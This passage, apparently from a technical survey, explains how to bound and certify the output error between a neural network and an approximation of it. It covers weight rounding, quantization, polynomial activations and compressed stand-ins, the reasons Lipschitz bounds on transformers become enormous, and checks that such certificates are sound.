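| Layer | Weight change | Largest input | Own error | Constants of later layers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.400 | 0.0160 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.673 | 0.0202 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
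| 3 | 0.02 | 0.868 | 0.0174 | 1 | 0.017 |

The total is 0.096, so a radius of 0.4 passes for δ = 0.1, and bisection raises the radius to 0.424. The actual error stays below 0.017 at every input, so any radius would be valid. The sum overestimates the error because it uses a slope of 1 for every tanh. It also adds the sizes of the errors, although they partly cancel because the first weight went down and the second went up.

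### The largest rounding error is hard to find

The sum can become useless on larger networks. Šíma and Vidnerová, in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, used intervals to bound rounding errors through a ReLU network for MNIST with 2,000 and 1,000 hidden units and weights rounded to 16 bits. The bound on a single unit's error was at most 0.016 in the first layer, 2.7 in the second and 85 at the output. The bounds for the ten outputs add up to between 586 and 852, but the largest total error on 70,000 actual images was 0.033.

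No efficient algorithm can close this gap in general. Šíma and Vidnerová proved that computing the maximum rounding error is NP-hard even for two layers. Their proof uses a known NP-complete puzzle, which gives a list of clauses with three yes-or-no variables each and asks for an assignment that makes exactly one variable true in every clause. For a clause with variables a, b and c, a network can compute

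ReLU(a − b − c) + ReLU(b − a − c) + ReLU(c − a − b).

For inputs between 0 and 1, this expression reaches its maximum of 1 only when one variable is 1 and the other two are 0. A network that adds these expressions over all clauses can therefore output the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. If all the output weights are rounded to zero, the rounded network always outputs zero, so the rounding error equals the original output, and finding its maximum solves the puzzle. If rounding instead reduces each output weight by 1%, the error is 1% of the original output, and finding its maximum is just as hard.

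Šíma and Vidnerová's AppMax method instead searches near data points. Each point lies in a region where no ReLU switches in either network. Both networks are linear there, so linear programming finds the exact maximum error in the region. Across the regions around all 70,000 images, the largest error was 0.099, three times the largest error at the images themselves. Because the regions do not cover every input, this is only a lower bound on the maximum over the whole domain and does not certify the approximation. The true maximum could lie anywhere between 0.099 and 852.

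Test accuracy was also a poor guide to output error in the experiments. Accuracy stayed at 98.30% when the weights went from 32 bits to 6. On a sample of 10,000 test images, the largest total error was 0.025 with 16-bit weights and 40 with 6-bit weights.

### Why separate bounds waste precision

A verifier for single networks can bound f and g separately and subtract the results. In the three-layer example, within 0.4 of the centre, f lies between −1.320 and 1.320 and g between −1.303 and 1.303. These ranges are exact, but subtracting them only shows that the difference is at most 2.62, about 160 times its true maximum. The bound is loose because it pairs f's maximum, at x = 0.4, with g's minimum, at x = −0.4.

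Keeping track of how each value depends on the input removes part of this loss. A zonotope is a set description that does so. It writes each value as a constant plus multiples of noise terms, which range independently from −1 to 1. The initial noise terms represent the input's position in its box, and linear layers transform the description exactly. A ReLU whose range includes zero needs an approximation with a new noise term. If its input z ranges from −1 to 3, the standard approximation is

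ReLU(z) = 0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375e, with e between −1 and 1.

If we bound two identical copies of this unit separately, the term 0.75z cancels in the subtraction, but each copy has its own noise term. The bounds therefore allow a difference of up to 0.75, although the true difference is zero. Each further layer amplifies such errors and adds new ones.

### Carrying the difference through the layers

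Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced, bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. For a linear layer with weights W_f and W_g, inputs a and b, and equal biases, the difference in the outputs is

W_f a − W_g b = W_g(a − b) + (W_f − W_g)a.

The first term carries the earlier difference forward and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. If the biases differ, their difference is a third term. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign.

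In the three-layer example, take x between 0 and 0.4. Negative inputs give the same differences with the opposite sign.

- The values entering the first tanh differ by 0.04x, so the values leaving it differ by between 0 and 0.016.
- The second layer doubles this difference and subtracts 0.03 times a value between 0 and 0.673. The result lies between −0.020 and 0.032.
- The output layer multiplies by 1.5 and adds 0.02 times a value between 0 and 0.868. The result lies between −0.030 and 0.065.

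The bound falls from 0.096 to 0.065 because the calculation keeps the signs. The certified radius for δ = 0.1 rises from 0.424 to 0.676.

VeryDiff, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, does this with three zonotopes: one for the values in f, one for the values in g, and one for the difference between them. The difference zonotope starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. At each layer, VeryDiff updates it using the other two, which supply the ranges needed for the changed weights and the activations. For two identical networks, the difference bound stays exactly zero, as a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates.

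VeryDiff requires networks of equal depth, but their layer widths can differ because it can pad narrower layers with zeros. Teuber and colleagues compared it with other verifiers on output-error bounds. Its median speedup was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the other. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup was more than 300-fold over α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks.

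The advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights, and it disappears when the goal is to prove that both networks always pick the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, because even a small difference in outputs can change the class when two scores are nearly tied. They therefore propose a weaker property that accounts for the classifier's confidence. VeryDiff certified 327% more test cases than α,β-CROWN on this property.

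### Quantized networks

Rounding only the weights leaves a network with ordinary activations. Full quantization also rounds the values that pass between layers and clamps them to a fixed range. With four bits, two after the binary point, a signed number can only be a multiple of 0.25 between −2 and 1.75. A fully quantized stand-in g is therefore a step function. It has no Lipschitz constant, so the layerwise sum with the constants of g does not apply. Swapping the roles of f and g in the proof avoids this problem because the sum then uses the constants of f.

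*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extends differential verification to fully quantized ReLU networks. The quantized input is a list of integers, and the radius limits how far each integer may change. The paper's small example has two input values and a radius of 1, so the region contains nine points. The largest error in that region is 0.044 if only the weights are quantized and 0.067 if everything is. For a 784-pixel image, the same radius allows about 10³⁷⁴ inputs, so checking each one is impossible.

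QEBVerif works in two stages. It first carries bounds on the difference between the two networks through the layers, either as plain intervals or as linear expressions in the earlier values. A ReLU on a given range can be always on, always off or undecided, while a clamped ReLU has six possible states, so each pair of units needs rules for 18 combinations. If the resulting bound exceeds the tolerance, QEBVerif translates both networks exactly into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a standard solver. Given enough time, this second stage can always decide whether the difference stays within the tolerance. The bounds from the first stage are added as constraints, which speeds up the solver.

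The researchers tested networks for MNIST and for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The networks had 310 to 4,890 units and used 4 to 10 bits for weights and hidden values. Both versions of the first stage gave much tighter bounds than subtracting separately computed ranges, and many cases no longer needed the solver. For classifiers, the property covers only the score of the class that f predicts at the centre. Errors in the other scores can be larger, so a user who needs every score within δ must check each one.

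Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, developed a faster method. It approximates rounding and clamping together, using one line and one noise term per unit, whereas handling them one after the other would add two noise terms. If a unit's range stays inside the clamping limits, the line is the input itself, and the error is at most half a rounding step. If the range crosses a limit, the method tilts the line to keep the error as small as possible. A slower version adds constraints that exclude impossible values, such as outputs beyond the clamping limits, and solves two linear programs for each output.

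The experiment used ten ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, tested around one centre. The table gives the width of the error interval and the running time, averaged over quantization to 6, 8 and 10 bits. The radius is in steps of 1/256.

| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif, linear expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 in 1 ms | 1.4 in 94 ms | 8.5 in 422 ms |
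| 6 | 7.7 in 1 ms | 4.7 in 170 ms | 14.9 in 485 ms |
| 13 | 175 in 3 ms | 112 in 413 ms | 74 in 611 ms |
| 26 | 1,108 in 3 ms | 706 in 691 ms | 435 in 660 ms |

An interval of width 1.4 allows an error of at least 0.7 in one direction, so even the best average width in the table is far too large to certify δ = 0.1.

The zonotope method falls behind at larger radii probably because it bounds the two networks separately. Going from 6 bits to 10 makes the rounding steps 16 times finer, yet at radius 19 it changed the zonotope widths by less than 0.3%, so almost all of the width must come from looseness in the two separate bounds, not from quantization. QEBVerif's bounds did improve with more bits. Debbas and colleagues tried giving both networks the same input noise terms, but the average width barely changed, which suggests that the looseness comes from the noise that the activations add inside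 each network. Since both methods are sound, a user can run both and keep the overlap of the two intervals.

### Polynomial activations for encrypted inference

In encrypted inference, polynomials replace the activation functions. A higher-degree polynomial gives a better approximation but slows the encrypted computation, so it matters how the designer divides the error tolerance among the units. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023) treats each unit's approximation error ε_i as an extra input to the network and computes a local Lipschitz constant L_i from that input to the output. The output error is then at most the sum of L_i ε_i over all units.

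The algorithm chooses the errors that minimize the total degree while keeping this sum below δ. For ReLU, the degree needed is roughly C_i/ε_i, where C_i depends on the unit's range. Without other limits, the best ε_i is proportional to √(C_i/L_i), so a unit whose error has four times the effect on the output is allowed half the error. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers, the largest observed error was at least 100 times smaller than the guaranteed bound of 0.01. Meeting the worst-case guarantee therefore takes polynomials of much higher degree than the observed inputs require.

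Kern and colleagues combine this treatment of errors with differential verification. They construct the polynomial network layer by layer:

- A verifier computes a range for each unit, allowing for the approximation errors of earlier layers.
- An algorithm fits a polynomial p to the activation σ on that range and bounds the gap |p − σ| by ε.
- An extended version of VeryDiff bounds the difference between the two networks.

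If the values entering a unit are z in the polynomial network and z − Δ in the original, the difference after the activation is

p(z) − σ(z − Δ) = (p(z) − σ(z)) + (σ(z) − σ(z − Δ)).

The first part is at most ε in size, and the bounds on the slope of σ limit the second. The guarantee holds over the whole input domain, so it needs no centre or radius.

| Network | Activation | Degree | Proven output error | Typical outputs |
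|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | ReLU | 119 | 2.93 | −32 to 20 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | GELU | 119 | 0.0003 | −19 to 25 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | GELU | 119 | 0.046 | −40 to 17 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | ReLU | 119 | 102 | −16 to 15 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | ReLU | 247 | 49 | −16 to 15 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | GELU | 119 | 27 | −14 to 17 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | GELU | 247 | 0.93 | −14 to 17 |
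| CIFAR-10, larger | GELU | 247 | 18.6 | −15 to 20 |

GELU gives much smaller errors because it is smooth. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the error of its best polynomial approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/degree. The two ReLU results for CIFAR-10 closely match this rate: roughly doubling the degree halves the proven error. For GELU, the approximation error eventually falls exponentially with the degree, and the same increase in degree cuts the proven error by a factor of 29.

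Fitting a separate polynomial to each unit also helps, because many units have narrower ranges than their layer as a whole. On a network that predicts the remaining life of machinery, this cut the error by a factor of at least 4.7 for high-degree polynomials.

For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the proven error bound is about as large as the outputs themselves, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing. The polynomial network still classified 75.1% of test images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the original. Kern and colleagues expect their bounds to be loose on deeper networks too. The bounds also exclude the noise that encryption adds, which they measured on samples at about 10⁻⁷ for the MNIST networks and 10⁻⁴ for the CIFAR-10 networks.

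### Stand-ins with no matching layers

When a newly trained network has a different architecture from f, or unrelated weights, there is no small weight difference to propagate through the layers. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) bounds the error of such approximations using Lipschitz constants or sets that contain all possible outputs.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) instead splits the input domain into boxes until simple bounds are tight enough. Here f is usually a formula for how a physical system changes over time, and g is a ReLU network that approximates it. In each box, the algorithm replaces f by its tangent at the centre plus an interval for the Taylor remainder. The verifier Marabou then searches for an input where g could differ from this enclosure by more than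 the tolerance. If none exists, the algorithm certifies the box. If Marabou finds one, the algorithm checks whether f and g really differ by too much there. If the enclosure was merely too loose, it splits the box, as in branch and bound.

The algorithm treats each output separately and prioritizes splits along the inputs that contribute most to the Taylor error. An output that depends linearly on the inputs may need only one box.

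The researchers compared this method with dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear formulas directly. For a water-tank model and a network with three layers of 64 units, their method took 0.56 seconds and dReal took 459 seconds. For a spacecraft model with seven inputs, the method took 95 seconds, while dReal had not finished after an hour.

When a stand-in fails on part of the domain, the method also shows where it is valid. One stand-in network predicted 50 future states of a system from its initial state, with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. The algorithm still found 29 inputs where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. It certified the other boxes, which made up 99.03% of the domain, in under three minutes. An application could use the stand-in in those boxes and the original network elsewhere.

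In the compression test, f was itself a network that had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. It had five layers of 1,024 units and 4.2 million parameters. The stand-in had five layers of 128 units and 67,000 parameters, 98.4% fewer. A ReLU network has no second derivatives with which to bound the Taylor remainder, so Mathiesen and colleagues used CROWN to enclose f between linear functions in each box. The verification used a tolerance of 0.6, checked 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours and 13 minutes on an eight-core processor. Because there were only three inputs, most of the difficulty came from the size of the networks.

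### Replacing transformer blocks

BlockCert applies the layerwise sum to transformers, the networks behind language models. It replaces each block in a transformer's stack with a separate implementation, records the error and adds up the effects. Its results depend on assumptions and measurements as well as a proof.

Andric proved the sum itself. The theorem requires a bound on each block's error at every possible input and a Lipschitz constant for each block. Andric had neither for real language models, so took the error bounds from measurements and assumed the Lipschitz property.

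The measurements used few prompts. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, was tested on four standard prompts totaling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totaling 251. Under BlockCert's rules, a block can count as certified if its error is at most 0.01 on 94% of the tested tokens, and the remaining 6% may have larger errors. In the terms used here, the certificate is a reproducible test report that doesn't cover other prompts.

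The replacement blocks also used exact copies of the original weights, run by different code, so their errors came only from numerical differences between the two implementations. With all blocks replaced, the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, changed by 0.00006 on the ten harder prompts. This is evidence that the blocks were copied correctly, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for a compressed block.

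Andric also estimated Lipschitz constants for five of the blocks, using a verifier to bound the constants of each block's feed-forward layers within a ball of radius 1 and estimating those of the attention part from the weights. The combined constants ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000 per block. If every block had a constant of 160,000, the sum would multiply an error in the first block by about 10¹⁰⁹. Given the measured error of 0.002 in that block, the bound on the output error would exceed 10¹⁰⁶, while the largest error Andric observed anywhere in the model was 2.13.

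An editing experiment shows the same gap. Andric scaled down part of block 15, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26. Six blocks later, at the end of the model, the largest change was 42.23, about ten times as much. Multiplying six constants of 160,000 gives an upper bound of more than 10³¹ on the amplification.

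## Transformers: why the worst-case constants become so large

A transformer block can have a Lipschitz constant in the hundreds of thousands, as in BlockCert, even when the spectral norms of its weight matrices are modest. Attention, layer normalization and residual connections all increase the constant, and the constants of successive blocks multiply.

### Why attention has no global constant

A transformer stores each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, and its attention layers combine information across tokens. For each token, an attention layer scores every token in the sequence with a dot product, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the token vectors multiplied by a matrix V.

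The score of token j for token i is (Ax_i)·x_j, where the matrix A comes from the model's weights. Softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, has a small Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues prove that it is exactly 1/2, where earlier work gave 1. The large constants come from the multiplications around softmax, because the scores multiply tokens by each other and the attention weights then multiply the tokens again.

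Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, first posted in 2020, proved that no global constant exists. The idea is easiest to see when each token is a single number, the score is a·x_i·x_j and V is 1. If x_i = 0, all its scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of the n tokens. Moving x_i away from zero shifts the weights towards tokens at one end of the range. The output then changes at the rate

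a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the rate has no upper limit. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the rate is 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to 5.76. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the rate is 6,667.

Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases doesn't help. They propose L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two transformed tokens. L2 attention has a global Lipschitz constant if the same matrix transforms both tokens. For n tokens, their bound on this constant grows like √n log n in the Euclidean norm and like log n in ℓ∞. But L2 attention computes a different function from dot-product attention, so it only helps someone who can train a new model.

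### Bounded tokens and long sequences

Attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, because its derivatives are continuous. Bounded inputs are a mild assumption. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the set of possible token inputs is finite, and normalization layers inside the network limit the length of every token vector.

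Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved an explicit bound. If no token vector is longer than B, the constant for a sequence of n tokens is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²B⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The last n accounts for changes in the vectors being averaged, and the term with B⁴ accounts for changes in the weights. The paper's proof actually gives n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which makes the bound up to twice as tight. In the paper's experiments, typical token lengths were 15.5 and 21.5 in two versions of BERT, an older language model. With B = 15.5, n = 100 and both norms equal to 1, the published bound is about 8,300.

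Some inputs do make the constant grow with √n. Suppose every token puts nearly all its attention weight on the same token. Moving that token by 1 moves all n outputs by about 1, so the combined change has a Euclidean length of about √n. Castin and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for every realistic sequence length. Growth with B² requires unusual arrangements of tokens. For almost any fixed arrangement, the limit of the constant as the tokens are scaled up is at most ‖V‖√n. If all the tokens are identical, the constant is ‖V‖ for any sequence length.

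Another known bound doesn't depend on n at all:

‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖B²) exp(2‖A‖B²).

In the same example it is more than 10²¹¹, so the √n bound is far better at any practical length.

Castin and colleagues also estimated the Jacobian norm of single attention layers on real text, using excerpts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In pretrained BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), so a sequence 16 times as long had about twice the norm. In pretrained GPT-2, it could grow even faster than √n. This does not contradict the theorem, because the length of GPT-2's token vectors changes with the length of the sequence, so B isn't fixed. On inputs built to make attention as sensitive as possible, BERT reached √n growth with tokens of realistic length. The slower growth on ordinary text therefore cannot replace √n in a certificate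 that covers every input in a ball.

A local bound can still be much smaller. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues that uses the actual attention weights. The largest term in this bound contains the norm of the softmax Jacobian, which is close to zero when each token puts almost all its weight on one other token. To use the bound in a certificate, we need limits on the attention weights throughout the ball, not just at the centre.

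### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. To avoid dividing by zero, software adds a small number ε to the variance v and divides by √(v + ε).

If the learned factors are 1, layer normalization stretches a small change in the token by at most 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance of the token's entries. A change that leaves the mean and variance the same to first order is stretched by exactly this amount. The global constant is therefore 1/√ε, reached when all of the token's entries are equal. With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 316. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no global constant without ε, because the stretch grows without bound as the variance approaches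 zero.

Most tokens are far from this worst case. A token with variance 1 has a gain of about 1, and a local certificate can use the gain near the actual token. Moving a token of d entries by a Euclidean distance ρ changes its standard deviation by at most ρ/√d. If d = 768 and the standard deviation is 0.5 at the centre, it stays above 0.463 within a distance of 1, so the constant there is below 2.2 instead of 316. In deeper layers, the same calculation needs a proven bound on how far the token can move.

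Removing normalization eliminates the factor 1/√ε, but it also removes the limit on the length of token vectors that gives the next attention layer a finite constant, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### Residual connections and a 12-layer example

If a sublayer has Lipschitz constant L, a residual connection (also called a skip connection) around it gives a factor of at most 1 + L. A transformer layer usually has two residual connections, one around attention and one around a small feed-forward network, so the bound for twelve layers is a product of 24 such factors.

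An example model processes 100 tokens of 768 entries each. Each sublayer normalizes its input first, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and learned factors of 1, so normalized tokens have a length of at most √768 ≈ 27.7. Attention has a single head with ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖ = 0.1. The feed-forward network has two matrices of spectral norm 1 with a GELU between them, which gives the network a constant of 1.13. Castin and colleagues' bound for attention is 2,660.

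| Assumption | Factor per layer | Bound for 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| worst case for every part | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁰² |
| normalization has a gain of 1 | 5,680 | 10⁴⁵ |
| also, attention has the constant √n = 10 | 23 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| every sublayer has the constant 1 | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| every sublayer has the constant 0.1 | 1.21 | 10 |

BlockCert's estimates for TinyLlama's blocks fall between the top two rows.

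For a constant stand-in with δ = 0.1, a bound of 10¹⁰² gives a radius of 10⁻¹⁰³. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so for inputs with values near 1, a ball of this radius contains no other input that a computer could represent in that format. The same is true in the third row. A cache such as LAWS needs radii for a complete language model, so its bound is the product over all the layers.

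Even if no sublayer amplifies anything, the bound is still 1.7 × 10⁷. A network reaches this bound if every sublayer returns its input unchanged, because each residual connection then doubles the signal. In a trained model, the sublayers add vectors in many different directions, but the product must cover the case where they all reinforce each other.

### Designing transformers with a known constant

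LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023, replaces every component that makes the constant large. Attention scores become cosine similarities, normalization only subtracts the mean, and learned weights shrink the contribution of each sublayer. However, computing the cosine requires a division that brings back the factor 1/√ε. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses settings that include ε = 10⁻⁶. With those settings and all weight norms equal to 1, LipsFormer's own theorem gives a bound of about 4 × 10⁸ for a single attention layer. The official code sets ε to 0, which may rule out any finite bound.

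Newhouse and colleagues instead removed layer normalization and limited the weights throughout training. They also changed two formulas. Each residual connection computes a weighted average,

(1 − α)x + α · block(x), with α = 1/24 for 24 connections,

so a block with a constant of at most 1 no longer increases the total. And attention divides its scores by the vector dimension d, not the usual √d.

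Their bounds measure each token by its root-mean-square (RMS) length, the Euclidean length divided by √d, and a sequence by its longest token. In this norm, attention with query, key and value vectors no longer than ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ has a constant of at most

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)).

The bound no longer depends on the sequence length n, because attention weights add up to 1 and a weighted average moves no farther than the token that moved most. The factor √n returns if the application requires a tolerance in the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence.

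The algorithm goes through the network twice:

1. It bounds the length of the tokens at every layer. Embeddings start with an RMS length of at most 1. Each block can multiply the length by the product of its weight norms, and the residual connection averages the result with the old length.
2. It uses these lengths to bound each attention layer, and bounds each feed-forward block by its weight norms. If the constant so far is L and the next block has the constant L_block, the new constant is (1 − α)L + αL · L_block.

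Two formulas in the paper give values that are slightly too small. The feed-forward blocks use GELU divided by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so that the activation has Lipschitz constant 1. The paper then incorrectly divides the block's constant by 1.1289 again. Across 12 blocks, correcting this multiplies the final bound by at most 4.3, and by only about 1.06 when all the norms are 1. The paper also extends the attention bound to other score scales s by multiplying it by √(sd), but the factor has to be sd. For d = 1, s = 4, a query of 0 and two tokens whose keys and values are 1 and −1, the output has slope 4 with respect to the query, while the formula gives 2. The largest models use s = 1/d, where both factors equal 1, so this error does not affect them.

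### Keeping the weights small

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways to limit the weight norms during training. Much depended on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη at each step. Shrinking and updating balance when

w(1 − λη) + η = w,

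so the norm w cannot grow past 1/λ. The more common optimizer AdamW has no such limit on its updates and gives no such guarantee.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same factor, whereas spectral soft cap mainly shrinks the large ones. It applies x − cx³ and then x + cx³ to every singular value x. With c = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while 0.1 stays the same to six decimal places. Multiplying the weight matrix by itself and its transpose applies these polynomials without computing any singular values. A suitable c provably offsets Muon's largest possible update exactly, so the weight norm never exceeds the chosen maximum.

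Spectral normalization divides the matrix by an estimate of its norm. In the large runs, the estimate came from two rounds of power iteration, and the true norms were about 10% above the intended maximum, so a certificate can't rely on that maximum.

In about 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower errors with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. With δ = 0.1, a constant approximation then has a radius of 0.05 per token. This radius is meaningful in embedding space, but it doesn't cover any change to the text if the embeddings are far apart. For example, two perpendicular embeddings of RMS length 1 are 1.41 apart.

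### From a bound of 10 to 10²⁶⁴

The larger test used transformers with 145 million parameters, trained to predict internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard model | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer, retrained | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
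| weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model that matched the standard accuracy also needed four times as much training text. The same architecture without weight limits failed to train.

The jump comes from the algorithm. When the norms are at most 1, token lengths never exceed 1, and every block and average has a constant of at most 1. The final bound of 10 comes mostly from a factor of 8 that scales the output scores.

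With norms of 16, the first attention layer has a constant of 16⁴ = 65,536, or about 2,700 after averaging. The bound on token length grows by a factor of about 47 per layer, and attention's constant scales with the square of this length, so the constant grows by a factor of about 2,200 per layer. For twelve layers, this estimate gives roughly 10²⁷⁴, with an exponent close to the reported one.

The bound on token length reaches about 10²⁰ by the last layer, but the largest single activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case and that the bound may be loose. Bound propagation might prove a similar limit within a small ball, but even if every token length stayed below 160, multiplying the layers' constants would still give about 10¹⁰⁷. A useful radius would also need better bounds on the attention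 weights and on how the layers combine.

A network can be accurate with a smaller constant than ordinary training produces. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small ReLU networks, not transformers, on CIFAR-10. Both reached about 45% accuracy, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. With δ = 0.1, the constant stand-in's radius is 0.0066 for the first and 0.000013 for the second. The network with the lower bound also kept more of its accuracy when the researchers attacked 2,000 test images. Still, 45% is low for this task, and the transformer results show that the trade-off can worsen quickly with size and depth.

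Brau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their October 2026 survey. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Convolutional layers can be built with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so a network of them has a constant of at most 1. They consider Lipschitz constraints better suited to stabilizing transformer training than to certifying transformers.

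### Long contexts without attention

Some language models, including recurrent networks such as LSTM and GRU and newer state-space models such as Mamba, replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update at every token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) studies whether interval bounds on such models remain informative as the text gets longer. The paper certifies labels using guaranteed ranges for the output scores, and these ranges also limit the error of approximating the scores by a constant.

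The answer depends on how the state changes. In Mamba, and in a simplified GRU called minGRU, each number h in the state follows

new h = a · h + u, with a between 0 and 1.

If a is fixed and each token adds an uncertainty of 0.01, the uncertainty in h levels off at 0.01/(1 − a), which is 0.1 for a = 0.9, however long the text is. In ten trained models of this kind, the looseness of the interval bounds hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens of context. But the bounds were loose at every length, allowing between 508 and 178,000 times the effect predicted from the models' actual gradients.

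Other state-space models, such as the complex version of S4D, rotate pairs of numbers in the state. An upright box containing a rotated box must be larger than it, and the excess compounds with each step. In the paper's example, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by a factor of 0.85, but makes the sides of the box 1.2 times as long. After 50 steps, a starting uncertainty shrinks to 0.0003 of its size, while the box grows 9,000-fold. Using disks instead of boxes avoids this growth, because a rotated disk is still a disk. In two trained models, the box bounds were too loose by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ even without extra context. The disk bounds were too loose by a factor of 5,000 to 6,000, which stayed nearly constant at every length.

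LSTM and GRU networks compute their update factors from the state itself. With interval bounds, their certified radius fell within 16 tokens to about one ten-thousandth of its value for an adjacent token, and it was zero from 128 tokens on. Zonotopes with more noise terms worked over longer distances. CROWN kept at least a tenth of the radius at a distance of 64 tokens, but took almost three minutes per bound.

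Xie and Alanwar also derived certificates for models like Mamba and minGRU that hold however many times a given passage is repeated before the document, even if each copy has different small changes. The state's range settles to a fixed interval, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of copies. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never qualified for these certificates. After training with the certificate as part of the objective, minGRU models classified 83.7% of film reviews correctly and had certificates against synonym substitutions for 72.2% of them. Mamba models also kept nearly all their certificates for any number of copies, but their accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

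Covering arbitrary text is much harder. The certificates covered 85.5% of documents for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU when the context could contain any number of copies of one neutral token, but none when it could contain any mixture of eight tokens. All these models had only two layers of width 64. The certified models above also had a limit on how long their state could retain information, and Xie and Alanwar found no detectable trace of the document in these models after 4,096 neutral tokens.

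## Checking that a certificate is sound and says something

Certificates usually come from programs, which can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues report the results of the 2026 verification contest, listing at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner. The six checks below start with soundness.

### 1. Every constant bounds the whole ball

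The first check is how each constant in the radius formula was obtained. A value at the centre, a maximum over samples or an average over data can lie below the true constant, which makes the radius too large. In the small tanh network, the Hessian is zero at the centre, so using that value as β would give the linear stand-in an infinite radius instead of about 0.37.

Sampling more points does not fix this. *CLEVER*, described in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), estimates the local Lipschitz constant by applying extreme value statistics to randomly sampled gradients. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) points out that a radius based on that estimate is not certified. If a function is steep in only 0.1% of the ball, 100 random samples have about a 90% chance of missing the steep part entirely.

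However, samples can prove a constant wrong. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* notes that the gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the same holds at every other point of the ball. The faulty form of LipSDP gave L = 1.41 for the small network, which is too low because the gradient at (−1, 2) has norm 2.22.

Rescaling is another quick test. In a ReLU network, halving one hidden layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant must not change. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) repeatedly applied this kind of rescaling to the last two layers of an MNIST network. Leino and colleagues' certifier then computed constants that were far too small, and reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and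 robust within a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it had certified, Tobler and colleagues found inputs within that distance that the network labelled differently.

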